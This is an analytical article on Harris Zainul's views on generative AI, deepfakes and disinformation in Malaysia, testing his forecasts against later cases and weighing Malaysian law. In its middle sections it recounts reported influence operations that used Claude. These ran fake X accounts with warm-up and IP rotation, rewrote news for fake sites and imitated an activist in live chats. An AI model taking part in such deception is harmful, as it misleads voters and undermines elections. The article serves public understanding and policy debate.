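# Harris Zainul on generative AI, deepfakes and disinformation in Malaysia

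## Who is Harris Zainul, and what has he said about generative AI?

Harris Zainul is a Malaysian policy researcher who studies disinformation, online safety and the regulation of large technology companies. He directs research at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur founded in 1983, and he co-founded the Centre for Responsible Technology, which opened in January 2026. Since 2023 reporters have also asked him about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. His remarks to them are few and short, and they are hard to understand without his essays and policy papers from 2019 to 2022, where he developed most of his views on false information.

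According to his ISIS Malaysia staff page, Harris Zainul has a law degree from Liverpool and a master's in international studies and diplomacy from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, and he once worked as a special officer to Malaysia's deputy prime minister. His first publications at the institute were about Southeast Asian diplomacy, Korea and foreign investment. He began to focus mainly on false information in 2019, when he was still a researcher. He was a senior analyst when the first AI interview appeared in May 2023, and deputy director for research by June 2024, when he gave closing remarks at an ISIS Malaysia workshop on AI governance.

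Harris Zainul comments on a regulator that has supported his centre, the Centre for Responsible Technology, and on companies he has worked with. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates online content and asks platforms to remove it, gave the centre "foundational support", according to the programme for the centre's *Responsible Technology Conference* of June 2026. The communications minister gave the keynote at the centre's launch. Harris's entry on the centre's *Our people* page names UNESCO, Google and TikTok among the partners he has consulted with. These ties could bias him in opposite directions, but they don't prove that any particular remark was biased. His sharpest criticism of the MCMC's fact-checking dates from 2020, years before the centre existed.

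AI is also not his main area of work. His colleague Farlina Said is the centre's AI and cybersecurity specialist. His entry is about regulating large technology firms and dealing with online harms. At the June 2026 conference he moderated the session on children's safety online, and another colleague moderated the one on AI companions.

### The terms he works with

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads knowing it is false, while misinformation is false information that people pass on without knowing it is false. *The COVID-19 Infodemic in Malaysia* (Zainul and Said, 2020) also distinguishes the two by intent. Zainul's usual Malaysian example is a wave of posts from April 2020 about the Rohingya, a refugee minority. As he told Amirudin (2021) of The Edge Malaysia, the posts falsely claimed that a Rohingya man was demanding full citizenship rights for the refugees, that Rohingya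 were clashing with police, and that the UN refugee agency was paying them an allowance.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In early 2026, scammers on TikTok imitated the face and voice of Malaysia's king, Sultan Ibrahim, and claimed that he was distributing Ramadan aid, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Scam Impersonates Malaysian King for Fraudulent Aid Scheme* (2026). In July 2025, police had investigated another TikTok scam that used a fake video of the king, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Malaysian King Used in Financial Scam* (2025). Synthetic media is a broader term for anything AI generates, whether or not it shows a real person or aims to deceive.

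Malaysians use the word "cybertrooper" for someone whom a political patron pays or organises to push messages online, often through fake accounts. Leong and Loh, two scholars of the country's digital politics, trace cybertroopers to a government new media unit that recruited political bloggers to answer the opposition. Those bloggers later became cybertroopers on social media and forums. Zainul's definition covers people acting for the government or for political parties. Malay Mail (2021) reported that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who took a broader view, had found private contractors, civil society groups, influencers and ordinary citizens using the same methods in Malaysia.

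A sockpuppet is an account that a person runs under a false identity, and a bot is an account run by software. Leong and Loh describe Malaysian cybertroopers working through sockpuppets, and the Oxford researchers found a mixture of human accounts and bots that mimic human behaviour. Zainul adds the "cyborg", an account that is automated at some times and run by a person at others. When Seraj (2026) of the New Straits Times reported on hateful comments under live streams of parliament's lower house, Zainul said that sockpuppets and bots were common in the region and were part of mainstream political messaging. He did not call those comments fake, and said that potentially inauthentic activity looks and feels the same as genuine activity.

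### What he had already argued

His writing on AI fakes begins with an opinion piece that the New Straits Times printed in February 2019, four years before the first of the interviews. It is also on the institute's site as ISIS Malaysia's *Tech threat to democracy* (2019). He wrote that the bots of the day were easy to spot because they looked for keywords and answered with preset messages, but that bots with better language processing would understand a post and reply to it in context. He explained that deepfakes were then made with two competing learning algorithms. One produced fakes and the other tried to tell them from real footage, and this competition improved the fakes. For faked audio, he cited VoCo, a program that Adobe demonstrated in 2016 and claimed could recreate any word in a person's voice from 20 minutes of recordings.

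He doubted that AI detection, which technologists had offered as the answer, would be enough. He expected operators to keep finding ways around companies' efforts to remove bots, and detection might correctly identify a fake video only after it had gone viral. He concluded that any new technology or regulation "will only extend as far as the people's digital literacy skills". That conclusion is too strong, because a platform that blocks a fake before anyone sees it has protected people whatever their skills. His point about timing is more convincing, and it recurs in nearly everything he wrote afterwards.

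A month earlier, in The Diplomat's *No Silver Bullet for Fake News in a New Malaysia* (2019), he had criticized the country's Anti-Fake News Act. The article is mostly about legislation, but in it he also rejected the broader idea that good information will beat bad information in open debate, because people are emotional and readily accept claims that fit their beliefs or their ethnic and religious identity. He has always wanted someone to intervene, and his objections have been about who does it and how.

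His January 2020 ISIS Malaysia essay, *Everywhere and nowhere cybertroopers and the battle for democracy*, is about organised campaigns rather than single falsehoods. He wrote that propagandists spread not only outright lies but also half-truths that harden distrust between political camps, and that they use bots to harass people or bury criticism under spam. He described deepfakes and better bots as the next step. He most feared the damage to online debate, because people can never be sure that the account they are talking to belongs to a real person.

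He recommended there that governments learn to identify cybertroopers, that politicians disclose which content comes from them, and that platforms tell users when an account is part of a campaign. The first recommendation is awkward because, by his own definition, cybertroopers may be working for the government. He did see a related danger, that authoritarian states would copy such measures to silence dissidents. His request to politicians remains relevant. Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia* describes how parties in the November 2022 general election engaged social media influencers to carry their messages on TikTok, which does not allow political advertising. Viewers may not know whose message they are seeing in such posts, even when no fake account is used.

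### The pandemic papers

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization began using the term "infodemic" for an excess of accurate and inaccurate information that makes it hard for people to find guidance they can trust. For the August 2020 paper with Said, Zainul reviewed the Covid-19 entries that Sebenarnya.my, the MCMC's fact-checking site, had posted up to 15 June. He excluded general warnings and a few clarifications that did not address a specific claim, leaving 353 fact-checks. He then coded each by hand for where the claim had circulated, its format, its subject, the apparent motive of whoever made it, and whether it was falsely attributed to an authority.

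WhatsApp appeared in 143 entries and Facebook in 126. Plain text was the most common format. About 70% of the claims were about what the authorities were supposedly doing or where the virus had supposedly spread. Eighty-six impersonated an authority, and 64 of those impersonated the government. The material was crude, but a typed message in the health director-general's name was enough to require an official denial.

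The motive figures are the weakest but most instructive part of the exercise. Zainul put 91% of the claims into a single category that combined trolling without a political aim and sincere belief, because the text of a rumour seldom reveals which it was. A colleague recoded a sample of about 15% and agreed with him on motive 96.3% of the time, against 70.4% for the type of claim. Much of the agreement on motive could be chance, since two coders who each put nine items in ten into the same category at random would agree on more than four in five. The exercise does show that a definition of disinformation based on intent is very hard to apply from content alone. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, and also that its sample was limited because the site relied on official denials and had little access to what circulated in closed groups.

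He therefore argues for literacy and reliable public information alongside punishment. He and Said argued that rumours may be a symptom of missing information. The government had announced its first lockdown with two days' notice and then kept changing the rules. In that first month, the site rebutted 54 false claims about what the authorities were doing, and prosecuting the people who shared them would not have told the public what the rules were.

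Deterrence also fails with people who believe what they share. By 12 July 2020, police and the MCMC had opened 266 investigation papers over Covid-19 falsehoods. Zainul published an article on the subject that August. According to its summary on the Lowy Institute's *Harris Zainul* page, such a crackdown is "unfair if people don't have the means to spot it". Fact-checks and removals come after people have seen a claim, and false claims come to feel true when people see them repeatedly. Zainul and Said therefore wanted official messages to "inoculate" the public by describing the likely kinds of falsehood in advance and teaching people how to check them. They still wanted penalties for deliberate falsehoods that cause harm.

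The coding can't show whether the literacy part would work, since it covers what circulated and not who believed it. Some of the skills on their list are also suited to an older kind of fake. A reverse image search exposes an old photograph of a crowded bus terminal passed off as new, which was one of the cases in the data, but a newly generated picture has no earlier original to find. The broader habit he described to Amirudin, of judging for oneself whether something online is credible, would apply better to generated pictures. He told her that people without it are "pretty much digitally illiterate", and that lessons in schools would miss the older generation. He also thought that trust in government, experts and one another played a critical part in how far falsehoods spread.

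By 2022 he had gathered these strands under the phrase "information ecosystem". Zainul (2022), in *Building a more robust and resilient information ecosystem*, does not formally define the phrase, but he clearly uses it to mean everything that affects whether people can find out what is true: newsrooms and their funding, platforms and their algorithms, fact-checkers, the law, and users. A failure in one part of this ecosystem spreads to the others. When advertising moves to Google and Facebook, newsrooms shrink and have fewer reporters to check claims in a crisis. If platforms publish only coarse figures on what they remove, officials do not know which falsehoods to answer. When the public stops trusting the government, as he and Said had warned in 2020, a fact-checking site that depends on official statements also loses credibility.

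He suggested making platforms pay for news, as Australia does, or earmarking part of Malaysia's tax on foreign digital services for newsrooms. He also wanted more detailed transparency reports and laws written for specific harms. He said little about AI here, mentioning deepfakes of politicians once, in brackets, as an example of a harm that a specific law might address.

### The record on AI since 2023

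He wrote every essay and paper discussed so far, alone or with Said. His comments on AI since 2023 reach the public through other people's articles, as quotations and reporters' paraphrases. The publications list at ISIS Malaysia, which runs to May 2026, has no signed piece from those years with AI in its title. What he has signed in that time is mostly about platforms, several pieces of it with Samantha Khoo, and the Malay-language interviews on the list deal with hate speech, fake news and the licensing of social media. The AI entries are these:

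- On 27 May 2023 Chia (2023) of Free Malaysia Today quoted his warning that AI could produce realistic false material in future election campaigns.
- On 25 February 2024 the same outlet reported his advice that a government task force on AI should involve stakeholders and avoid knee-jerk reactions.
- On 11 October 2024 Benar News quoted him in a report on TikTok, which had laid off nearly 500 content moderators in Malaysia and planned to replace them with AI.
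- On 25 April 2025 Azmi (2025) of the South China Morning Post quoted him in a report on an AI-generated image of a durian farm, which had inflamed a land dispute in the state of Pahang and which, according to Malaysiakini's *Durian land row* (2025), the MCMC was already investigating.

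## What did he expect AI to do to disinformation, and what happened?

Zainul made most of his predictions about AI in a May 2023 interview with Chia. He thought that sophisticated AI propaganda would not appear in that year's state elections, and that bots would not soon replace accounts run by people. He expected large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to make political propaganda more efficient to produce. He said the "dark horse" would be AI-manipulated images, videos and audio, because people tend to believe what they see and information is chaotic around an election.

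These forecasts aren't fully consistent. He ruled out AI disinformation in the state elections because it took money and time to set up bot accounts that could run a campaign of false stories. But one person can fake a recording of a candidate without any bots, send it to a few WhatsApp groups and rely on people who believe it to spread it. His argument therefore applied only to automated campaigns, and the dark horse, a faked recording, could have appeared at any time, including August 2023, when six states voted.

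As far as anyone has shown, it didn't. When Chia wrote, researchers and observers had found no concrete evidence of AI-made propaganda in Malaysia. Official figures published later weakly support this. Free Malaysia Today's *Over 5,400 fake image takedown requests from MCMC since 2022* (2026) reports that platforms removed 4,955 deepfaked or otherwise manipulated images at the MCMC's request between January 2022 and mid-January 2026. A deputy minister's yearly figures, in Bernama's *Deepfake Content Targeting Women A Concern, Nearly 7,000 Takedown Requests* (2026), add up to 4,206 removals for 2024 and 2025. If both counts cover the same kind of content, platforms removed at most about 750 images in 2022 and 2023 combined, and those would include non-political fakes. The figures wouldn't include AI-written text. The forecast was probably right, but it was an easy one because it only had to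 hold for eleven weeks.

### Bots and hired hands

Zainul had expected since 2019 that bots would learn to read a post and reply in context. In 2023 he told Chia that the main obstacle was the cost of bots that could run on their own and "create and respond to political topics in a cohesive manner". Hiring someone to manage fake accounts was cheaper.

Whether that is true depends on the size of the campaign. A campaign that hires people pays for every account, month after month, because one person can only keep up so many false identities. A campaign that uses software pays a large sum to build it and then very little for each extra account. Let F be the cost of building the software, N the number of accounts and m the length of the campaign in months. Let w be the monthly cost of an account that a person runs, and c the monthly cost of one that software runs. Software is cheaper once

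N × m × (w − c) > F.

If c is close to zero, a tool that costs as much as 6,000 months of hired work on a single account pays for itself in half a year with 1,000 accounts. Zainul in effect expected the tool's cost, F, to be too large for a Malaysian campaign to break even soon. Calculating the break-even point in ringgit would require a cybertrooper's wage and a vendor's price. His expectation could fail if F fell, as it does when a language model writes the software, or if a vendor built the tool once and split the cost among several customers.

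An early sign came in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on an operation that used Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, to run about 100 political personas on social media. Claude wrote their posts in local languages, with humour and sarcasm, and decided when each account should comment, like or reshare. Two years earlier, Zainul had thought an operation much like this would be too expensive.

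Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections that its operators had built with Claude. They loaded it with census data and millions of voter records, which they used to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies over race, religion and royalty. They also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software "warmed up" each account by making it look real for a while before using it, and kept changing its cookies and IP address. Users could set on a dashboard how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

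Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm, which it said sold access as a paid service. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the firm denies taking part in, knowing of or approving the operation. Anthropic did not name a customer, and the fact that a request would have benefited the prime minister doesn't show that he or anyone near him made it. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the MCMC denied any involvement and said it was reviewing the matter. By mid-November the Malaysian government had asked Anthropic for information, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til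 at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story on a Danish fact-checking site.

If Anthropic's account is right, the case seriously weakens the cost argument, because a language model did much of the building and the vendor could spread the remaining cost over every client who paid for access. The case is weaker evidence against the forecast. Zainul was talking about bots that write and answer political posts coherently, and the accounts in the Malaysian operation mostly seem to have done cruder work, such as reposting material and pushing up view counts.

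Another case from Anthropic is closer to what he had in mind. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved. So by 2026 AI could readily produce coherent replies. But people still oversaw the operation, with a committee approving content and managers reviewing it.

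None of this establishes how many hired workers the bots have replaced. Anthropic sees only its own users, and it chose these cases because they were notable and new. If Zainul was right when he told Seraj in February 2026 that potentially inauthentic activity looks genuine, outside observers can't tell from an account's posts whether a person or software runs it. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, announced that the authorities had identified more than 8,410 fake accounts exploiting race, religion and royalty since the 2026 Johor state election, according to The Star's *Over 8,400 fake social media accounts exploiting 3R issues identified, says Fahmi* (2026). That number alone doesn't show how many of them were run by people.

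In 2026, Zainul described a mixture of bots and human work. He told Seraj that campaigns in Indonesia and the Philippines use sockpuppets and bots to make their narratives look organic, and "digital labour" to create and support those narratives. This is compatible with his forecast that bots would not replace people in the "near future", a phrase vague enough to make the forecast hard to disprove. He did not repeat his argument about cost, and I doubt it would hold up now.

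### Cheaper to produce

His forecast about language models has held up better. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write articles and to give real ones a political slant, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Kenya, a single operator used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous.

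The Malaysian operation also had a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Its software copied legitimate Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published the result under invented bylines. The site also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without crediting them. A news story rewritten this way can be entirely accurate and still deceive readers about who published it and why. Zainul had allowed for something like this in 2023, when he said that propaganda written with language models might or might not include false information.

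Zainul predicted only that AI would make disinformation more efficient, and he was right about that, but producing more propaganda doesn't mean that it persuades anyone. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far such campaigns spread. Operations in this category have put material on several platforms, with no evidence that real communities picked it up. A China-linked operation used OpenAI's models to write comments and make images about American data centres and tariffs, and OpenAI likewise did not suggest that it had shifted public opinion. Both companies have a limited view, however. Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still building it, which keeps the reach low, and it can't follow the content directly once it has left Claude.

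### The durian picture

The best-documented Malaysian case of a misleading AI image involved a land dispute rather than an election. It happened in April 2025 in Raub, a district of Pahang known for its durians, where the state and local farmers had long fought over orchards on government land. The state's ruler had said that his "blood boils" at the encroachment. Within a week, the authorities had felled more than 1,000 trees, many of them expensive Musang King durians.

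Then, as Azmi reported, a man posted an AI-generated picture of durians growing beside a clearing in deep forest to Prompters Malaya, a Facebook group for people who make things with generative AI. His caption suggested that he had taken it at a "hidden spot" nobody had discovered yet. Members of the group had good reason to assume that the picture was artificial, but other people shared it elsewhere without that context. Some people took it as evidence of more illegal farms hidden in the forest. The regulator, the MCMC, questioned the man who posted it and said the image had led to speculation and "negative perceptions" about illegal planters in Raub.

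This could have happened without anyone lying. The caption might have been a joke or scene-setting for an audience that knew what the picture was, and the people who passed it on might have believed it. Under the definitions Zainul uses, the picture would then be misinformation at most. It isn't a deepfake either, since it doesn't show a real person. Zainul had the same difficulty judging motives when he coded pandemic rumours.

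It is harder to say how much harm the picture did. The dispute was already bitter and the felling had already begun. There is no count of how many people believed the picture or thought worse of the farmers because of it.

Zainul told Azmi that the public must learn that AI images can now look highly realistic, and should treat them with caution. He thought this especially true of manipulated videos, which challenge the notion that "seeing is believing", a saying he had also used in 2023. The advice is reasonable but doesn't help much here, because the picture was a still and a careful viewer could have found no reason to doubt that durians grow in a forest in Pahang. Knowing where the picture came from would have helped, but that information was lost when people shared it.

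In the same article, Benjamin Loh, a communications scholar at Monash University Malaysia, said that Photoshop had already made this kind of manipulation possible, but that AI had made it "far more accessible". He thought the government could do more to raise awareness, but doubted its commitment to regulating a technology it was promoting. Zainul did not make this criticism of the government in his quoted remarks.

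### Scams with famous faces

Zainul was thinking of voters when he called manipulated media the dark horse, but much of it has been used for fraud. In January 2024, the communications ministry told the MCMC to ask Meta to take down Facebook videos in which deepfaked Bernama TV presenters promoted dubious investments, according to the OECD's *Malaysia asks Meta to remove AI deepfake Bernama TV scam videos* (2024). Scammers had also used a fake video of the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Azmi reported that by 2025 they were spreading fake pictures of the king under arrest to lure people to phishing sites. They later copied the king's voice for the false offers of Ramadan aid. The deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, listed the imitations of Anwar and the king among her concerns in The Vibes' *Scam content surges as regulator removes over 43,000 posts in three months* (2026).

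A trusted face is useful to scammers because, as Zainul said, people believe what they see. Scammers also have an easier job than propagandists, because they can profit from a handful of victims, while a fake aimed at an election has to change many votes.

Identified deepfakes are still a tiny part of online fraud in Malaysia. The Sun reported that from January to mid-August 2025 the MCMC asked platforms to remove 439 pieces of deepfake scam content, 363 of them on Facebook, and the platforms removed 417. The Vibes reported 98,503 removals of scam content of all kinds in 2025. Even scaled up to a full year, the deepfake removals are less than 1% of that total. The true share could be higher, because whoever handles a complaint may not notice or record that AI was involved. CSNET's *Prof. Badrul in The Star* (2026) puts Malaysians' scam losses in 2025 at RM2.97 billion, but that figure covers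 every sort of scam, so it can't all be blamed on AI.

### What the removal counts measure

According to the most recent official total, reported in The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026), platforms removed 13,883 deepfakes and manipulated images between January 2024 and October 2026 after public complaints and requests from the MCMC. Awani's *713 kandungan deepfake libat pemimpin politik diturunkan* reports a narrower count of 713 removals, covering deepfakes of political party leaders between January 2025 and 15 September 2026.

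If the two counts use the same categories, party leaders account for about one in twenty removals since the start of 2025. Even that may overstate the amount of political propaganda, because Anwar leads a party and a fake investment advertisement with his face could be counted among the 713. Much of the rest may be sexual. When Teo gave an earlier total in March 2026, she described the problem as inappropriate content, especially content targeting women. Police arrested a 16-year-old suspected of selling AI-generated pornographic images of classmates in the same month as the durian picture.

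The totals may not track how many deepfakes there are. Complaints rose from 917 in 2024 to 3,612 in 2025 and 7,967 in less than half of 2026, according to Bernama's *Over 11,600 Deepfake Content Taken Down Since 2024* (2026). Some of that must be growth in the number of fakes, and some could be people learning where to complain. Removals then seem to have slowed. Platforms had removed about 11,600 items by June, so the November total leaves about 2,300 for the following four and a half months, or some 500 a month, compared with more than 1,300 a month earlier in the year. The supply of deepfakes is unlikely to have fallen by more than half while they were getting easier to generate, so a change in complaints, in enforcement or in what officials counted is a likelier explanation.

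Officials change what they count. In August 2025 the communications ministry reported 41,394 removals of AI-created disinformation since January 2022, according to The Star's *Fake AI content purged* (2025). Two months later the deputy minister reported 2,354 removals of deepfakes since the same date, and separately a much larger figure for false content in general, according to Bernama's *2,354 Deepfake, 46,966 Fake Content Taken Down Over Three Years Since 2022* (2025). The August figure is more than seventeen times the deepfake figure. Police in Singapore don't keep a count, because identifying AI-generated content usually takes detailed forensic work, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026).

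A fake is also removed only if someone sees it and complains, the MCMC finds a breach of the law or the platform's rules, and the platform agrees. Fahmi stressed the platform's decision when he rejected claims that the MCMC was a political tool. He said in an interview, reported by Akmal (2026) in *MCMC alat politik?*, that even a complaint from him would not guarantee a removal. Fakes in private WhatsApp groups can escape this process, and WhatsApp was the most common source in Zainul's own pandemic data.

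The counts give even less information about the videos' effect on voters. A removed video might have had ten viewers or a million, and the platform might have removed it after all of them had watched it. To find out whether it changed a vote, researchers would need to know who saw it and how those people would have voted if they hadn't.

### The campaigns of 2026

By November 2026, AI-made videos of politicians were spreading on Malaysian social media. The Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association warned that anyone with a smartphone and 15 seconds of audio could make a convincing fake of a candidate, according to The Star's *Election deepfakes now 'dangerously accessible', says cyber consumer group* (2026). The program Zainul cited in 2019 needed 20 minutes of recordings. It is still unknown whether the fakes sway voters, which was what worried him.

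The operation that Anthropic exposed has become a political issue. Neow Choo Seong, the communications director of the Barisan Nasional coalition, asked why a private technology company had found it before the Malaysian authorities did. He also asked what assurance there was that no similar operation was running undetected ahead of the next general election. Zainul does not appear to have commented publicly on the operation or on the November videos.

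Not every suspicious campaign involves AI. Malaysiakini's *Umno claims Zahid target of 'coordinated smear campaign' following state polls wins* (2026) reports that on 4 December, after winning in state polls, the party Umno alleged that many social media accounts were repeating the same messages in a coordinated smear against its president, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi. The claim is unproven, and cybertroopers were using that method long before they had language models.

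## Does he think Malaysia needs new laws against deepfakes?

Zainul has never given a plain yes or no. In the May 2023 interview, he told Chia he was worried that people were adopting AI "quickly and quietly", without regulation, disclosure or punishment for those who spread disinformation. But he was "equally worried" that a rushed law would increase the risk of censorship and make people keep quiet about lawful things for fear of prosecution. He advised the government to be careful and detailed, whether it amended old laws or passed new ones.

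Part of the first worry, that penalties were missing, is odd if taken literally, because Malaysia already had punishments for spreading falsehoods. He had listed them two years earlier while objecting to heavier ones. He probably meant that none of them dealt with AI, or with people who deceive on purpose. Either way, he saw missing penalties as a problem, so he was not against legislation as such.

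By February 2024, a new tool could make realistic videos from a written prompt, and an MP, Syahredzan Johan, had called for a government task force on AI because he feared that people would use such videos against political opponents. That month, Chia (2024) asked Zainul more directly whether the government should review the Penal Code, the country's main criminal statute. He answered that the government first had to identify the dangers AI poses to Malaysians. He supported a task force made up of government officials, academics, policy analysts, civil society and the private sector. He also warned against "technophobic" reactions that could make Malaysia miss out on the productivity gains from AI.

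He neither called existing law sufficient nor proposed a new offence. He came closest to proposing one in an aside in his 2022 paper, which gave deepfakes of politicians as an example of a harm that a specific law might address. In his quoted remarks, he also doesn't specify a deadline or any powers for the task force.

Some of the dangers were already easy to identify. Facebook had carried deepfakes of newsreaders selling investments a month earlier, and Chia's article mentioned a Hong Kong firm that had lost about US$26 million to a scammer using a deepfake of an executive. Still, his order of work makes sense, because a scam, a political smear and a pornographic image harm different people in different ways. Lawmakers who haven't separated them may write one vague offence to cover everything, roughly as Malaysia had done twice in the previous six years.

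### Two fake news laws

The Anti-Fake News Act dates from April 2018, a month before a general election that the government lost. It lasted until December 2019, according to Kok's *Suppressing Fake News or Chilling Free Speech*. Zainul's January 2019 article in The Diplomat called it "botched". He thought its aims were vague and its definition of fake news so broad that people could not know what would break the law. The maximum penalty was a fine of RM500,000, six years in prison, or both, which he considered disproportionate for "mere speech". The Act also put almost all the liability on people who created or shared false material, and gave social media companies no direct duty to remove it.

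He didn't expect the heavy penalties to work either, citing research showing that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Anonymous accounts make it hard to catch anyone. That argument applies at least as well to deepfakes, whose makers may be in another country.

He wanted a new or amended law in the Act's place, with one clear objective and narrow wording. His example was a French law against manipulating information, which applied only during official election periods, though he accepted that it had critics. He also thought that most everyday fake news was relatively harmless, and that it was legitimate to ask whether the law needed to deal with it.

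In March 2021 the government tried again, with an emergency ordinance on false news about Covid-19 and the state of emergency. It issued the ordinance without public consultation and brought it into force the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia revoke fake news ordinance* (2021). The definition, quoted in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Emergency ordinance on fake news in force from 12 March 2021* (2021), covered anything "wholly or partly false" on those two subjects, including visuals and audio recordings. It would have covered both a deepfake of the health director-general and a neighbour's mistaken message about a nearby infection.

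Zainul and Chua (2021) called the ordinance too blunt. It allowed up to three years in prison and a fine of RM100,000. Until then, the authorities had relied on section 505(b) of the Penal Code, with a maximum of two years, and section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, with a maximum of one year and RM50,000. Zainul and Chua mainly objected that a longer sentence can't deter people who don't know a message is false. The ordinance still covered these people, because it didn't require an intention to deceive if the message caused fear or alarm. People often share alarming messages to warn their families.

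They also objected that scientists were still debating parts of the evidence on Covid-19, so even a careful person could pass on something false. They added that a crackdown could push conversations into closed groups, which fact-checks seldom reach, and convince conspiracy believers that the government had something to hide.

Only some of this applies to deepfakes. Someone who forges a video of a minister knows it is fake, so a defence of honest mistake mostly protects the people who forward it. An offence limited to making a deceptive fake, or knowingly spreading one, would avoid much of what Zainul and Chua disliked in 2021. Zainul has not made this distinction himself when talking about AI, and it wouldn't always be easy to apply, as the durian picture showed.

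According to a summary on his ISIS Malaysia page, he said in a December 2022 interview about fake news and hateful content that new laws alone would not be enough, and that lawmakers needed to study and refine any new law so that it reached its intended target.

The day after his 2023 interview appeared, The Vibes' *Govt should mull reinstating anti fake news act* (2023) reported the view of an academic who drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that existing laws dated from the 1990s or earlier and could not deal with increasingly complex offences. Age alone is a weak objection, because an old law against cheating still applies when the cheat uses new software. The need for new laws depends on whether the wording of each old offence covers what people now do with AI.

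### The white paper he assisted with

ISIS Malaysia published *Future of Malaysia's AI governance* in November 2024. In it, Said and Nabilah (2024) advise against rushing into "hard" regulation, meaning binding law rather than guidelines and standards, because they fear it could hamper innovation or weaken trust between users, industry and government. Zainul is one of four people they thank for assisting, but this doesn't show that he shares their conclusions.

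Yet they also find that the Child Act 2001, the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 and related penal laws are "insufficient to safeguard Malaysians" when deepfakes threaten people's safety. The two positions are compatible because Said and Nabilah are open to strengthening existing criminal law soon, while a high-level task force works out exactly how people misuse AI and which harms the law must forbid. The task force's job is more definite here than the one Zainul described in February. But their executive summary doesn't explain what the child protection laws lack, and that point is disputed.

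The paper grew out of a workshop in June 2024, where 39 people from government, universities, business and civil society voted on proposals. In the group that discussed law, "new hard law" and "higher punishments for harms" got no votes, while standardised, high-quality transparency got the most, with six. Microsoft supported the workshop, and someone from Microsoft Malaysia gave feedback on the paper. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in light regulation, though the Bar Council and the MCMC were also represented there. With so few votes, the result is weak evidence of opinion outside the workshop.

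### A minister's face in a scam advertisement

Suppose a deepfake on Facebook shows a minister recommending an investment, and a viewer sends money. *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes* (Lim, 2025), a law student's survey of the statutes, identifies two relevant sections of the Penal Code, section 415 on cheating and section 416 on cheating by impersonation. It is already a crime to dishonestly deceive someone into handing over property, whatever tool the scammer used, so a special deepfake offence would add little here.

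Offenders are hard to catch. Police recorded 454 frauds involving deepfakes in 2024, with losses of RM2.72 million, or about RM6,000 a case. Lim writes that the perpetrators are often untraceable, and doubts whether the police have the expertise to find them. The Penang Institute, a policy think tank, adds that most AI scams come from abroad and that Malaysian law has no provision for freezing assets across borders or for rapid takedowns. It also points out that the Computer Crimes Act 1997 is about unauthorised access, which a scammer doesn't need in order to generate a fake voice on his own computer.

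The minister could sue for defamation if the advertisement damaged his reputation and he could find the publisher. He could also complain to a commissioner under the Personal Data Protection Act about the misuse of his face, but he couldn't claim compensation under that Act. Lim wants to amend it so that victims can sue both the people who misuse their likeness and the platforms that publish the result.

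Lim concludes that existing offences cover most misuse of deepfakes and that a separate AI statute might only create confusion, though she criticises the law for being reactive. The Penang Institute wants an AI statute, partly because no Malaysian law defines synthetic media. Lim has the better argument for this case, since a court can convict someone of cheating without a definition of synthetic media. A definition becomes necessary when a law regulates the material itself, such as by requiring labels.

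### A fake video of a candidate

The Election Offences Act 1954 is the obvious law to use against a forged campaign video. According to a 1999 guide by Aliran, a Malaysian reform group, election law forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are meant to reduce his chances of winning. It also forbids false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, if they are made to help another candidate. A more recent SAYS guide, *Can You Lose Your Right To Vote In Malaysia?*, still lists false statements about candidates among the Act's offences.

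A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe or announcing her withdrawal might therefore break the law. The law is less clear on a video in which she promises to abolish a popular subsidy, because that concerns her policies more than her character. A fake endorsement by a national hero damages nobody's character and may fall outside these rules. Nuurrianti Jalli, a media scholar, notes in Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* (2026) that the Act doesn't expressly mention AI-generated content, so it is uncertain whether a deepfake could lead to proceedings for electoral misconduct.

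Even a perfectly worded offence might be enforced too late, because Malaysian campaigns last about two weeks and a conviction months afterwards doesn't let voters vote again. Jalli asks whether the Election Commission or the MCMC would decide, in the last 48 hours before polling, if a viral clip was misleading people. When she wrote in mid-2026, Malaysia had announced no election rules on synthetic media that would answer that question.

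Malaysia also had no rules for open use of the technology. On 18 July 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched PMX AI, a digital double that looks and sounds like him. The company Zetrix AI built it as an initiative of his party. It answers the public's questions on WhatsApp, helps people use government services and gathers voters' sentiment. This raises a problem even if nobody is deceived, because a voter may not know whether she is hearing from the government or the party.

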